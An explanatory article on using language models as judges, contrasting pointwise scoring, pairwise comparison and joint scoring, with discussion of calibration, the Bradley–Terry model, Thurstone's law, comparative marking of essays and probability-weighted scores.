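# Whether language models can judge an idea on its own or only by comparison

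## Scoring, comparing and verifying are different tasks

Developers use large language models to grade answers as well as produce them, because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers call a model that grades answers a judge. A judge may grade other models' work, or it may grade its own attempts at a problem without outside feedback, which is called self-verification.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) described the formats that most later work uses. The judge either compares two answers or grades a single one, and the prompt can include a reference solution if one exists. The paper also noted that grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but may miss small differences. The grades are also likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. The number of pairs grows with the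 square of the number of answers, so 16 answers make 120 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

Single grades can also saturate, meaning that most answers receive the same top score. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) reports a programming problem with 16 candidate programs, four of them correct. The judge scored each program by itself and gave 12 of them a perfect 10, so at least eight wrong programs received full marks. Such cases have led some researchers to doubt that a language model can judge an answer in isolation at all. Whether they are right depends on which of several tasks "judging" refers to.

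### One question and three prompts

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, discuss a problem from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students. Three positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

x^log₂(yz) = 2⁸ · 3⁴,  y^log₂(zx) = 2⁹ · 3⁶,  z^log₂(xy) = 2⁵ · 3¹⁰,

and the task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz. Two triples fit. One is 4, 8 and 18, with product 576. The other consists of their reciprocals, with product 1/576, which is the right answer.

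Suppose a judge has three candidate solutions. Candidate A answers 576 because it assumes, without justification, that all three numbers exceed 1. Candidate B answers 1/576. Candidate C, invented for this example, answers 1/64 after losing a factor of 9 in the arithmetic. The judge can receive three kinds of prompt.

| Task | Answers in the prompt | What the judge must return | A possible reply |
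|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | A | a rating from 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Pairwise comparison | A and B | the better answer, or a tie | B |
| Joint scoring | A, B and C | a rating from 1 to 10 for each | A 1, B 10, C 1 |

The last two rows can overlap. Singh and colleagues put two answers in one prompt, ask for a rating of each and count the higher rating as the win, so their method is both pairwise comparison and joint scoring. For mathematics, their scale runs from 1 (certainly incorrect) through 5 (uncertain) to 10 (certainly correct). They use the same scale for single answers, so that any difference in the results comes from the presence of the second answer.

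The replies in the table are close to what happened. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, attempt the HMMT problem 128 times. It gave the correct answer, 1/576, in 45 attempts and 576 in 67, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. They then had the same model score one of the wrong solutions 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. The solution averaged 9.95 alone, with 19 scores of 10, and 2.60 in groups, with 17 scores of 1 or 2. They chose this one solution to one problem as an illustration, but the size of the difference explains why the format of the prompt has attracted so much attention.

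### Order, verdict and probability

Ordering means ranking better answers above worse ones. A threshold verdict is a decision about whether a single answer is correct, or whether it is good enough. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated judge gives an 80% chance of being right are right.

A judge can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, suppose three judges each score 100 answers out of 10, and 60 of the answers are right. Each judge accepts answers that score 7 or more. The score also gives the probability that an answer is right, so 9.5 means 95%.

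| Judge | Score of every right answer | Score of every wrong answer | Order | Verdicts at a pass mark of 7 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.5 | 9.0 | perfect | accepts all 100, 40 of them wrongly | 90% for answers that are never right |
| Q | 7.5 | 6.5 | perfect | all correct | 65% for answers that are never right |
| R | 6.0 | 6.0 | none, all answers tie | rejects all 100, 60 of them wrongly | calibrated: 60% stated, 60% right |

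Judge P always picks a right answer over a wrong one, but it is useless for deciding whether to accept an answer on its own. Moving the pass mark to 9.25 would fix this. However, finding that value requires answers already known to be right or wrong, and the judge has to keep scoring at the same levels afterwards. If it gives right answers 8.5 and wrong ones 8.0 on the next question, it still ranks them correctly, but the new pass mark rejects them all.

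Judge R shows the opposite failure. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has zero calibration error but gives no useful ranking. Changing the scores without changing their order preserves the ranking but can make the scores poorly calibrated.

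Researchers usually measure ordering and probabilities with different statistics. For ordering, they report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Judges P and Q both reach 1.0, and R gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. For probabilities, a common choice is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. P scores 0.33, Q 0.21 and R 0.24, so R does better than P on this measure even though P orders the answers perfectly and R cannot order them at all. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score.

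The same split occurs in real systems. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) added a verification step to a system that answers medical multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence moved closer to actual accuracy, but the AUROC fell on three of four question sets, by 0.018, 0.064 and 0.033. The step had pulled all the confidence scores towards the system's average accuracy, making the system more like Judge R.

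Readers therefore need to check which task a paper measured. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking statistics. Some papers present ranking results as calibration. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) is more careful and reports no calibration figure, because only the order of its output scores is meaningful.

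### Why comparisons fix no zero point

A set of wins and losses can yield numbers as well as an order. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its theory and uses. Each item i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

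P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Two items of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A strength gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model typically means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

The formula uses only the difference sᵢ − sⱼ, so adding the same constant to every strength leaves every prediction unchanged. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers fit the data exactly as well as 102, 101 and 100. By convention, statisticians make the strengths sum to zero or set one chosen item to zero. Zero then means "average for this batch" or "as good as that item", not "correct". Three wrong solutions can receive the same strengths as three right ones. Relating the strengths to an absolute standard requires information from outside the comparisons, such as an anchor, an item of known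 quality.

The gap widens when there are many questions. A judge normally compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all the strengths for one question changes none of the comparisons. If an answer to one question has a strength of 1.5 and an answer to another has 0.5, we can't tell from those numbers which is more likely to be right.

Singh and colleagues state the limit more strongly. They say a choice model such as Bradley–Terry determines strengths only up to monotonic transformations, meaning any change that preserves order. This is true of a bare ranking, but the Bradley–Terry formula also fixes the sizes of the gaps, so doubling all strengths would change a predicted win probability of 73% to 88%. From this they infer that absolute scores lack a common scale, which does not follow from the statistics. Wins and losses alone cannot establish a zero point, but a judge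 that finds a division by zero in a proof has used information that no record of wins and losses contains. Pointwise scores may still turn out to be poor, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

### Many attempts and one choice

Much of the interest in judging comes from a simple way to use more computing power, letting a model try a problem several times and keeping the best attempt. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of ten problems, and 18 of the 40 attempts are correct. Its pass@1 is 45%. If eight of the ten problems have at least one correct attempt, its pass@4 is 80%. If a judge then picks one attempt per problem and chooses a correct one for six problems, the accuracy after selection is 60%. The selection gap, which is pass@4 minus this accuracy,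 is 20 points. No judge could score above 80%, because two of the problems have no correct attempt to pick.

These gaps are large for current models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points between pass@1 and pass@5, and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9. It is difficult to capture such gains by choosing among the attempts. When Gemini-3.1-Pro judged its own eight attempts at each task in an earlier version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the accuracy of its choices levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, even though it scored the attempts repeatedly and in groups.

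Choosing among attempts, whether by separate scores or by tournaments among a model's own answers, requires only that a right answer come out on top. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties all four at the top leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74, even if its scores look sensible across other questions. Landesberg also recalibrated the scores of five judges with a rule that never reverses their order. The correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judges captured barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points.

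### Where the choice of task matters

A leaderboard ranks models by their average performance over many prompts, and the Bradley–Terry model can produce that ranking from votes between pairs of responses. Whether training needs only comparisons is less clear. A reward model, which assigns the score that training then tries to raise, often learns from human choices between two responses to the same prompt, and those choices provide information only about differences between responses. Yet *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students among the uses that call for calibrated absolute judgements. When a student hands in one solution, for example, the grader has nothing to compare it with. Filtering research ideas can require either a ranking or absolute judgements. Picking the five most promising of 200 ideas for laboratory time requires a ranking,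 but discarding every idea that does not merit an experiment requires judging each idea on its own, since even the highest-ranked one may not merit an experiment.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

One claim is that language models rank answers better when given them together than when scoring them one at a time. A stronger claim is that they have no usable standard for judging a single answer. Singh and colleagues come close to the stronger claim when they write that existing models work without "a globally comparable scale of solution quality".

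There is good evidence, with exceptions, that models judge responses better by comparing them than by scoring each alone. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, judges that rated two responses together were up to 18.0% better at picking the preferred response than judges that rated each alone. Their absolute ratings also improved, by up to 12.4% on a standard accuracy measure (Macro-F1). Landesberg found that on 7,000 pairs, switching from separate scores to direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a full count of the tokens spent, comparing all pairs did worse than separate scoring for both judges tried. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives a reason for caution about wins in direct comparison. The average scores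 of two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 for the two judges, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still named winners when comparing responses directly, but many of those choices flipped when the comparison was repeated.

Evidence that models judge better by comparison (the weak claim) does not show that they can judge only by comparison (the strong claim). A judge might correctly accept or reject 80% of single answers, half of which are right, and pick the right answer from 90% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Such a judge would compare better than it scores, but its verdicts on single answers would still be useful. Establishing the strong claim would require showing that verdicts on single answers are barely more accurate than always giving whichever verdict is more often correct, or that a score's meaning does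 not carry over from one question to the next.

In one group of four solutions to the HMMT problem that Buvanesh and colleagues reproduce, three answered 576 and one answered 1/576. The judge noticed the disagreement, worked out that positive numbers may be smaller than 1, and rated the three wrong solutions 1 and the correct one 10. Those ratings are correct as absolute verdicts as well as in their order. This example therefore does not show that the judge lacks an absolute standard. When it scored the wrong solution alone, it may have had a good standard and missed the error.

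## Why comparing can be easier than scoring

The judge in the HMMT example rated one wrong solution far higher when shown it alone than when shown it in groups. Several mechanisms could produce such a gap, and some apply to people as much as to language models. Psychologists have studied them for about a century, and examiners and statisticians have since tested when comparisons work better than scores.

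### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people are inconsistent. A person who sees the same two handwriting samples on different days may prefer the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value. In any one comparison, the sample that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins. The law relates the typical values S₁ and S₂ to the share of wins:

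S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and x₁₂ is the first sample's share of wins, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. When it is large compared with the true gap, the weaker sample often wins.

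The most important term here is r, the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single comparison. Thurstone's example is a person who looks at both samples "in a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily". Both seem better than usual, so r is positive and much of the error cancels when one judgement is subtracted from the other. Contrast has the opposite effect. If one unusually fine sample makes the other look worse, r is negative and the difference becomes noisier. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complex material such as handwriting, and set r to zero to make the equation easier to use. This assumes that judging one sample does not influence the judgement of the other, which removes the effect that could make a side-by-side judgement better than two separate ones.

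The law also doesn't require judgements to be correct. Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that its proportions are of similar judgements, not correct ones. For example, a judge who always prefers the longer of two essays would satisfy it.

### How many levels people can name

People are poor at naming levels on a scale. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people identified one item at a time. In one, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and gave each a number, and the experimenter then told them the correct one. They never made mistakes with two or three different tones and rarely did with four, but they often did with five or more. No matter how many tones were used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to naming six tones perfectly. The average across all the attributes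 Miller reviewed, including loudness, saltiness and line length, was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

The difficulty was not just that the tones sounded alike, since changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 made little difference. Listeners who could name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not name all ten in a single series. Stewart, Brown and Chater emphasise in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that people can have this difficulty even when they can tell any two neighbouring items apart perfectly.

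Stewart and colleagues propose that people name levels by comparing each item with the one before. Suppose a listener has just learned that the last tone was number 3. If the next one seems two steps higher, the listener answers 5, without needing a lasting memory of how tone 5 sounds. As evidence, they point out that answers drift towards the previous item. In one experiment they cite, participants had to guess numbers without seeing any items, and their guesses still drifted towards the number the experimenter had last announced as correct.

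Psychologists dispute this account, which implies that at least some apparently absolute judgements are really comparisons. Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to report the size of the jump from one line length to the next, the step that the relative account depends on. People did this badly, and their errors followed a different pattern from errors in naming the lengths. When people had to find a matching line among eight on the screen, their errors resembled naming errors, with the most mistakes in the middle of the range. Guest and colleagues concluded that people probably compare each item with examples stored in long-term memory. A separate objection is that the relative model fails to predict higher accuracy after large jumps. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this once its parameters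 are better estimated, although it underestimates the effect.

Both accounts involve comparison, but a judge that relies on recent items has none to compare with when it sees a single answer in a fresh prompt, while one that relies on stored examples can still do well if those examples are good. A language model scoring a single answer must get its standard from training or from instructions in the prompt, and we cannot infer how good that standard is from these findings about people.

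Miller's limit applies to items that differ in only one respect. When six properties of a sound varied at once and listeners rated each property separately, their answers carried 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories. To get around the limit, Miller suggested comparing items, judging more attributes, or making several absolute judgements in a row. Checking a proof line by line is an example of the last method. So the limit is a better reason to distrust a judge that scores essays on a 100-point scale than to distrust one that checks each step of a proof.

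### Comparative marking of school work

Educational researchers have applied Thurstone's idea to exams. In comparative marking, examiners see two essays at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, then turns their choices into scores. Daisy Christodoulou, an advocate of the method, argued in 2018 that humans are "very bad at making such absolute judgements" as giving an essay a mark. Comparisons also avoid the problem that some examiners are stricter than others, since a strict examiner and a lenient one can still agree on which essay is better.

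Early results looked excellent. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays by comparing them in pairs, and reported a reliability of 0.97. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays rather than error, so 1 would be perfect. The method was adaptive, meaning the software used earlier results to pair essays of similar estimated quality.

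Critics suspected that adaptive pairing inflated the reliability figure. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, an account from the method's developers, acknowledges that a 2015 investigation by Tom Bramley found a problem in the pairing algorithm. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), show that the figure can mislead. In their study of 150 English essays by students in England, adaptive comparisons had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for comparisons between random pairs. Yet the adaptive scores were worse at predicting how the same students did in other English assessments.

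Benton and Gallacher then tested whether putting two essays side by side improves the judgement. Seventeen other examiners had each marked all 150 essays in the ordinary way. For every pair in the random-pair study, the researchers took one of these examiners' marks for the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They broke ties at random and fitted the same kind of statistical model to the results. The table gives the correlation of each method's scores with the students' other results.

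| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Pairs rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
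| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Pairs rebuilt from separate marks did about as well as real comparisons, so on these essays the benefit seems to have come from the number of judgements and how the model combined them. Each rebuilt pair used two marks from the same examiner, so that examiner's strictness cancelled out even though the examiner had never compared the essays. A comparison took 3.5 minutes and a mark about 7, but the method needed so many comparisons that it took longer overall than double marking and predicted no better.

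A newer study, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), found a similar result. It compared pairwise judgements with a simplified mark scheme in which examiners chose only a broad level for each of two skills. Scores from about 19 comparisons per essay had a correlation of 0.74 with marks on a similar essay, and the average of five simplified marks had a correlation of 0.73. With four comparisons per essay the correlation was 0.61, and with a single simplified mark it was 0.62. Both studies used experienced examiners, who presumably know well what each level looks like, so untrained people may benefit more from comparing.

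### When comparisons beat scores

There is a simple argument that scores should always be at least as useful as comparisons. Anyone with two scores can work out which is higher, but nobody can recover two scores from a single preference. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about the thing measured, so reducing two scores to a preference cannot add any.

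Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) explain why this fails for people in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* The inequality covers only comparisons computed from existing scores. A person who compares two things directly may never score either one, and may use a process less prone to error. The same could be true of a language model, because adding a second answer to the prompt changes the model's input.

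They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly given either a scoring or a comparison version. The researchers then turned each worker's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Five tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could count errors. For the tagline and search-result tasks, which had no correct answers, the figures are how often workers disagreed with each other.

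| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, comparison computed from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
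| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison had a lower error rate in every task, by 2 to 29 percentage points. Workers picked the longer of two distances correctly 83% of the time, but their written estimates put the two distances in the right order only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Differences in strictness between workers cannot explain the gap, because both estimates in each pair came from the same person.

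A lower error rate does not settle which method gives better estimates, since a score still says more than a preference. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how much less noisy comparisons need to be. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the error in one score, and σ_o that of the error in the difference a judge perceives when comparing two items. Suppose there are d items and n judgements, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. With the best possible method of estimation, the worst-case squared error per item is

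scores: (d/n) · σ_c²

comparisons: between (d/n) · 0.0008κ · σ_o² and (d/n) · (5/κ²) · σ_o²

The quantity κ depends on how widely the items differ in quality relative to the comparison noise, and is never more than 1/4. Since d/n appears in every expression, it cancels. Comparisons are certain to give the smaller error if

(5/κ²) · σ_o² < σ_c².

Scores are certain to win if σ_c² < 0.0008κ · σ_o². Between the two limits, the theorem doesn't establish which is better. Even with κ at 1/4, a score must be about nine times as noisy as a comparison before comparisons are guaranteed to win. Comparisons can win when the difference in noise is much smaller, so the paper recommends collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

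In a follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed for a wider family of models that the errors from comparing and scoring shrink at the same rate as the number of judgements grows, and differ only by constant factors. If comparisons give half the squared error of scores with 1,000 judgements, they should give about half with 10,000. But both errors become small, so the advantage may stop mattering for a practical decision.

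In the 2014 experiments, the researchers also estimated the true values by combining answers from five workers at a time, drawn repeatedly from each version of three tasks. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the truth (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.547 from comparisons and 0.085 from scores. Comparisons also had lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores had slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). Before measuring these errors, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates so that its highest and lowest values matched those of the truth, which supplied the zero point that comparisons lack.

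Comparing separately assigned scores can also be useful when the judge is a language model. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) analysed 480 responses that GPT-4.1-nano had scored one at a time, using scores from the stronger GPT-5 as the reference. The smaller model gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85 out of 1, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference. But when it gave two responses different scores, the one it scored higher also had the higher reference score 73.6% of the time, or 64.1% if ties are included and counted as half right. Sood concludes that such judges are better at ranking responses against each other than at measuring quality on an absolute scale. The model did not need to see two responses together to produce this ranking, though, since it came entirely from separate scores.

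### Noise that cancels within one prompt

Thurstone's generous mood gives one precise reason why a language model might order answers better when it sees them together. Suppose answer A is truly 1 point better than answer B, and the random error in each score has a variance of 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the judge scores the answers in separate prompts, the errors are independent and their variances add up to 4.5. The standard deviation of the difference is √4.5, or 2.12. With normally distributed errors, the chance that A scores higher is

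Φ(1 / 2.12) = Φ(0.47) ≈ 68%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations.

Now suppose that 1.5 of the 2.25 comes from something that affects every answer in a prompt equally, such as how strictly the model happens to read the scale on that run. When both answers are in one prompt, this part raises or lowers both scores together and disappears from the difference. Each score contributes only its remaining 0.75, so the difference has a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The chance that A scores higher is now

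Φ(1 / 1.22) = Φ(0.82) ≈ 79%.

In Thurstone's equation, this amounts to raising r from 0 to 2/3. Accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, although the judge detects nothing new about either answer. Each score still has a variance of 2.25, so scoring A next to B would not help if the task were to accept or reject A at a fixed pass mark.

The noise that cancels here changes with every run. If a model always scores ideas one point too high, their order isn't affected in either format, because the extra point drops out of the difference even when the scores come from separate prompts.

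### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging several scores for each answer reduces the same noise. With k independent runs, the variance of the difference falls from 4.5 to 4.5/k for separate prompts and from 1.5 to 1.5/k for shared prompts. In the example, the chance of putting A first changes as follows.

| Runs averaged | Separate prompts | Shared prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
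| 3 | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 93% | 99.5% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Averaging three separate scores for each answer works as well as using a shared prompt once. As more runs are averaged, the shared prompt's advantage grows slightly, from 11 points to 13, and then disappears. Averaging only three or four runs therefore cannot rule out shared noise as the explanation for the advantage. Averaging also has no effect if a model's settings make it return the same score every time.

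Averaging does not remove errors that recur on every run. Suppose the judge overlooks a flaw in B whenever it sees B alone, and so overrates B by 1.5 points on average, which makes B appear half a point better than A. Averaging more scores then makes the judge wrong more often, and it puts A first 41% of the time with one score each but only 15% of the time with 20. If A handles correctly the step that B gets wrong, showing the two side by side can draw the judge's attention to the flaw and prevent the error. If comparison still does better than scoring after heavy averaging, the explanation must be either a recurring error of this kind or a problem with the scale itself, such as a judge giving both answers 10 every time.

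An answer's average score can also show whether comparison does more than cancel shared noise. Shared noise makes scores in the same prompt move together but does not change each answer's long-run average. In the HMMT example, the wrong solution's average fell by more than seven points when other solutions were present, which cancelling noise cannot explain. The solution got a 10 in nearly every separate run, so more of those runs would probably not have exposed the mistake.

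If a judge gives lower scores on average when it sees answers side by side, it may have found errors, or it may be marking down sound answers merely because more polished ones appear beside them. To tell which, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong. If the judge is finding real errors, only the wrong answers should lose points.

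## What a score given to one answer measures

A language model that gives an answer a score of 8 has also computed how likely it was to give each of the other scores. Software that records only the 8 discards those probabilities. This causes some of the ties and clustered scores that researchers attribute to judging answers one at a time.

### From probabilities to a number

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. When the next token should be the score, most of the probability usually falls on the numbers of the scale. The software picks one of them, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

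Suppose a judge scores two answers out of 10 in separate prompts.

| Answer | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Chance of 9 | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | 8 | 8.25 |
| B | 35% | 55% | 10% | 8 | 7.75 |

Keeping the most likely score produces a tie. Drawing at random puts A ahead 51% of the time and B ahead 12%, with ties in the other 37%. The probability-weighted mean multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

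weighted mean = Σ P(s) · s

For A, this mean is 7 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.35 = 8.25. The mean separates the two answers in a single run, and averaging many randomly drawn scores would converge on the same values. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities vary with that reasoning, so further runs still add information.

Yes-or-no verdicts lose information in the same way. A judge may give "yes" a probability of 0.97 for one answer and 0.81 for another, yet accept both. *Auditing the Judge* therefore uses the probability itself as the score:

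p(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no)),

where q adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, such as "Yes" and "YES".

To read these probabilities, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, had to find the digit that gave the score in replies that also contained phrases like "Step 2". Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its judges, reports only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the study assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from that list. Scales that go above 9 are harder to handle because some models write a two-digit number as two tokens. Several leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, don't reveal token probabilities at all.

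### Ties and crowding near the top

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 judges score every response ten times in isolation. The most consistent judges gave their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with some judges giving rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

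The next table shows how often three of the judges scored the preferred response higher, the same or lower. GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

| Judge | Scale | Higher | Tied | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (70B) | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (70B) | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 (20B) | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
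| InternLM2.5 (20B) | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Doubling the number of levels reduced ties for all three models, but the benefit varied. Llama's correct orderings rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so the finer scale mostly revealed real distinctions. InternLM's correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, so the finer scale separated its tied answers about as well as guessing would.

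A much finer scale may not reduce ties, because judges use only a few of the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the GPT-5 judge that Landesberg studied gave only about 20 different scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call this heaping in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, and suggest that models learn it in training. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". Different models also heap on different numbers. When two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored how much fear of immigration survey responses expressed, their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An 8 from one judge may therefore mean something different from an 8 from another.

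### What the weighted mean recovers

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean score with the most likely score. They tested four judges in three prompt formats on five sets of responses, with and without written reasoning, for 120 cases in total. In 92 of them, the mean matched people's preference between responses more often than the most likely score did.

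Their results for scoring each answer on its own from 1 to 9 show where the improvement comes from. These figures are for RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 response pairs, and the model gave each score without reasoning first. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, mean | Pairs tied on most likely score | Accuracy of the mean on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
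| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

GPT-4o got 72% of the tied pairs right, instead of an effective 50%. A 22-point gain on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points overall, and the actual gain was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, against an actual gain of 7.1. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from pairs that the most likely score left tied, and the judge did have a useful preference on those pairs.

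Wang and colleagues also tried a 99-point scale, which helped only when the score came from the whole set of probabilities. GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the 9-point scale. Using the mean instead, rounded to the nearest whole number, cut ties to 3%, and on those tied pairs the unrounded mean was right only 53% of the time.

Asking for reasoning first often reduced accuracy. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039, and the accuracy of the mean fell from 88.0% to 87.4%. Llama's fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. Their judges date from 2023 and 2024, before models trained to reason at length became common, and most of the pairs tested general response quality. A judge that has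 to find an error in a long proof has more to gain from reasoning first.

### When direct scores match comparisons

Licht and colleagues measured fear of immigration in survey responses, negativity in campaign adverts and grandstanding in congressional hearings. People had already compared pairs of these texts, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into reference scores. The researchers then had language models either compare the texts in pairs or score each one from 1 to 9, using the weighted mean. The table shows the rank correlation with the reference scores for the two largest models, with five worked examples in each prompt.

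| Property | Qwen-2.5-72B, comparing | Qwen-2.5-72B, scoring | Llama-3.3-70B, comparing | Llama-3.3-70B, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

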